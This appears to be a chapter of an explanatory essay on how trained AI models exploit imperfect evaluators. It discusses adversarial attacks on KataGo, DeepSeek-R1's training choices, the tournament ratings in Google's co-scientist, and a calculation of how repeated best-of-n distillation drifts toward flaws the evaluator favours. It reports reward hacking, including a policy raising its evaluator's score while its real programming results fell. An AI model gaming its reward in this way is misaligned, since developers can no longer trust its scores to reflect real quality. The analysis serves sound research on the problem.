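Most of the new attacks still used ring-shaped groups, as KataGo's developer also pointed out in an online discussion of the results. One new kind of attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 positions.

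Every defence worked well against the attacks it was trained on, but none stopped an adversary trained afterwards. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never learn to judge unusual positions. This qualifies the encouraging results from language-model and robot experiments in which the evaluator was corrected along the way, because corrections can remove the mistakes that the current optimiser has found and still leave others that the next one will find.

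### Why DeepSeek rejected process reward models for training

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Its developers had tried process reward models and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
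- Training against a model's scores "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the evaluator takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

In the same passage, the developers report that these evaluators are good at reranking finished answers and assisting a guided search. In large-scale reinforcement learning, however, they found that the benefits were small compared with the extra computing required.

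This is the most direct statement from a major developer that one kind of evaluator is more useful in search than in training, but it is less conclusive than it looks. Only the last of the three reasons concerns exploitation, and the other two would also be problems for a pruner. The passage includes no measurements, and it cites the earlier experiments by Gao and Snell and their colleagues for its claims about reward hacking and search. The developers caution that their failures don't prove the approach can't work.

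Their training algorithm also doesn't use a value model. One reason is that a model like R1 often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes it hard to predict the final result from a partial solution. These revisions should also make early pruning riskier, because the model may still correct a mistake made near the start.

### Ten thousand steps against a rule, four hundred against a preference model

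DeepSeek's other choices are better evidence about learned models as objectives. It trained a first model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps on problems whose answers a program could check, either against a known answer or by running code on test cases. The developers avoided learned evaluators because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

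For general requests, which no program can check, R1's developers did use a learned evaluator as part of the reward. They used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training against it could lead to reward hacking. In an example run they show, the evaluator's score kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces programming problems fell.

The Codeforces results are an imperfect stand-in for the true score, because this evaluator learned to judge helpfulness, not programming. The fall in those results shows that training did damage, but part of the fall may be due to the model losing programming skill while learning something else. Guo and colleagues don't report how much real helpfulness changed in that run.

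The evaluator was also one step removed from human judgement, because it learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared. The developers ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order, kept only clear preferences, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths. These are sensible precautions against known biases, but they can't remove a consistent preference in DeepSeek-V3's judgements.

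In the final stage, R1's score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard and from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, two tests of general helpfulness. A version of GPT-4 judges both, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the comparisons that trained its evaluator. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what model judges score highly. Votes by people are better evidence. A week after its release, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. But users voted on the finished model, so their votes can't isolate the effect of the last 400 steps.

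DeepSeek's experience suggests that the source of a reward matters more than whether developers use reinforcement learning. The company used the same algorithm to train for thousands of steps against rule-based rewards, but only hundreds against a preference model. The tasks also differed, so this shows how much training the developers thought was safe, but it isn't a controlled comparison.

### Tournaments of scientific hypotheses

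Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, produces research hypotheses that no program can check, though laboratory experiments can test some of them. Its language-model agents write the hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in simulated debates. The winner of each comparison gains rating points, and the system puts more effort into refining highly rated hypotheses. Researchers have tested a few of its proposals in the laboratory, including existing drugs it suggested for a type of leukaemia. Some of these drugs reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the tests.

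The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. They are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, in which a lead of 230 points means a 79 per cent chance of winning. Such scores measure only what the judge prefers. If later hypotheses get higher ratings than earlier ones, they may be better, or they may just be more appealing to the language model that judges them.

A laboratory test is independent of the judge that rates the hypotheses. An overrated hypothesis can waste an expensive experiment, but its rating can't affect whether the drug works. This protection covers only the hypotheses that reach the laboratory. For the rest, the tournament does both the pruning and the selection, so a scientist who uses an untested proposal is relying on the judge's ratings.

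A few successes are also weak evidence that the tournament helped. If 3 of the 5 top-rated drugs work in the laboratory, but 3 of 5 low-rated ones would have worked too, the ratings did not improve the selection. To measure exploitation, researchers would have to test some of the losing hypotheses and some from earlier rounds.

### Training on selected outputs

A selector leaves the policy's weights alone, so a mistake affects one answer at a time. This changes if developers use the selected answers as training data:

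1. The current policy writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. An evaluator, a test or a search selects the best ones.
3. The developers train the policy to imitate the selected answers.
4. The new policy replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

The method's name depends on how developers carry out step 2. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, they keep the answers that pass a check or a threshold. In best-of-n distillation, they keep the answer that an evaluator scores highest. In expert iteration, they use a search to produce better outputs than the policy could alone, then train the policy to produce those outputs without the search.

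DeepSeek used one round of rejection sampling while training R1. A partly trained version wrote several solutions to each problem, and the developers kept the correct ones, removing any that mixed languages or were hard to read. For some problems, DeepSeek-V3 judged correctness by comparing the solution with a reference answer. The round produced about 600,000 examples, and the developers added 200,000 on other subjects.

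They then trained the original base model on this collection. It solved 78.1 per cent of AIME problems, compared with 74.0 per cent for the model that had written the solutions. Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model from another company, reached 72.6 per cent when trained on the same collection, but only 47.0 per cent when trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Training on selected text can therefore pass most of what one model learned to another. If a biased evaluator had selected the text, the trained model would presumably have learned the bias too.

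### How repeated rounds turn a selector into an objective

A short calculation shows what happens when an evaluator makes the selection in every round. As before, u is an answer's position in the evaluator's ranking of the original policy's answers, and the best of n answers falls below u with probability uⁿ. If the new policy imitates the selected answers perfectly, this is also the probability that a single answer from the new policy falls below u. The best of n answers from the new policy then falls below u with probability:

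(uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²)

Two rounds of best-of-16 are therefore equivalent to one selection from 256 drafts, and k rounds to one selection from 16ᵏ. The table applies this to two earlier examples, the evaluator that ranks a worthless 1 per cent of answers highest and the one-in-a-billion flaw that outscores every honest answer.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent number of drafts | KL divergence, in nats | Average quality, worthless top 1% | Frequency of the rare flaw |
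|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.8 | 0.79 | 1 in 60 million |
| 2 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.08 | 1 in 4 million |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.3 | almost 0 | 1 in 240,000 |
| 5 | about 1 million | 12.9 | almost 0 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 4.3 billion | 21.2 | almost 0 | 98.6% |

A developer who checks after one round sees a large improvement, from 0.49 to 0.79, but after the second round most answers are worthless. After eight rounds, the policy produces answers with the rare flaw as often as the policy trained by reinforcement learning in the earlier example, although nobody has trained it to maximise a score. The loop generates only 128 drafts per prompt over those eight rounds, while a single selection would have needed 4.3 billion to get the same result.

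Real loops fall short of this in one respect, because a policy can't imitate an answer that never appears. With a million prompts, the first round produces 16 million drafts, and the chance that any of them contains a flaw that occurs once in a billion drafts is only 1.6 per cent. But the loop can still reach such a flaw in stages, through milder, more common forms, as reinforcement learning can and a single selection can't.

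In the loop, an exact test can stop changing the policy after one round, whereas a ranking keeps pushing it towards higher-scoring answers. Suppose 10 per cent of a policy's answers are right and 1 per cent of the wrong ones pass the test by accident. Then 8.3 per cent of the passing answers are wrong. A policy that imitates those passing answers perfectly will also be wrong 8.3 per cent of the time, but all its answers will pass, so a second round changes nothing. If the developers let an evaluator choose the best of the passing answers, each round will again push the policy towards answers the evaluator scores highly. Real policies also generalise from what they imitate, so they may still find new ways to pass a weak test.

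Ordinary reinforcement learning can be seen as a version of this loop with many small rounds. DeepSeek's algorithm samples 16 answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and receive a reward of 1, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the policy moves on to new questions. Best-of-16 distillation takes larger steps and ignores all but the highest-scoring answer, but it also keeps selecting from a policy shaped by earlier selections.

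A KL penalty also restrains reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's did so only loosely. The developers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved within each 400-step interval but not over the whole run.

### Loops with a search inside them

KataGo was trained by expert iteration. Its policy learns to imitate the moves its own search selects, and its value model learns to predict who wins the resulting games. A better policy makes the next search stronger, which gives the policy better moves to imitate. The final result of each game corrects the value model in every round, and this was enough to take KataGo far beyond human strength. But the results correct the value model only on the kinds of position that occur in training, and self-play evidently gave KataGo too little practice with ring-shaped groups.

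DeepSeek tried to build a similar loop for language. Its developers used a tree search guided by a value model to answer training questions, trained both the policy and the value model on the answers, and then searched again. Guo and colleagues report that this was difficult to scale up. Text has far more possible continuations than a Go position, and when the developers limited how far the search could extend each branch, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well, and because it guided every step of the search, its quality limited the quality of the new training data.

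The developers conclude that tree search with a pre-trained value model can improve answers while a system is running, but that improving a model through repeated rounds of its own search remains a major challenge. As with process reward models, the evaluator was more useful for a single search than for repeated training. The developers attribute the difficulty with repeated training to a weak value model and a huge search space, and don't say whether the policy exploited the value model's mistakes.

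*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which developers label solutions, train an evaluator on them, use it in search or reinforcement learning, and collect the new solutions as data for the next evaluator. The source of the labels determines whether the cycle corrects mistakes or preserves them. Some of the systems it covers get labels from formal proof tools or from running code, which can contradict the evaluator. In others, one model both writes and scores the solutions, so a mistake it makes in both roles passes unnoticed into the next round.
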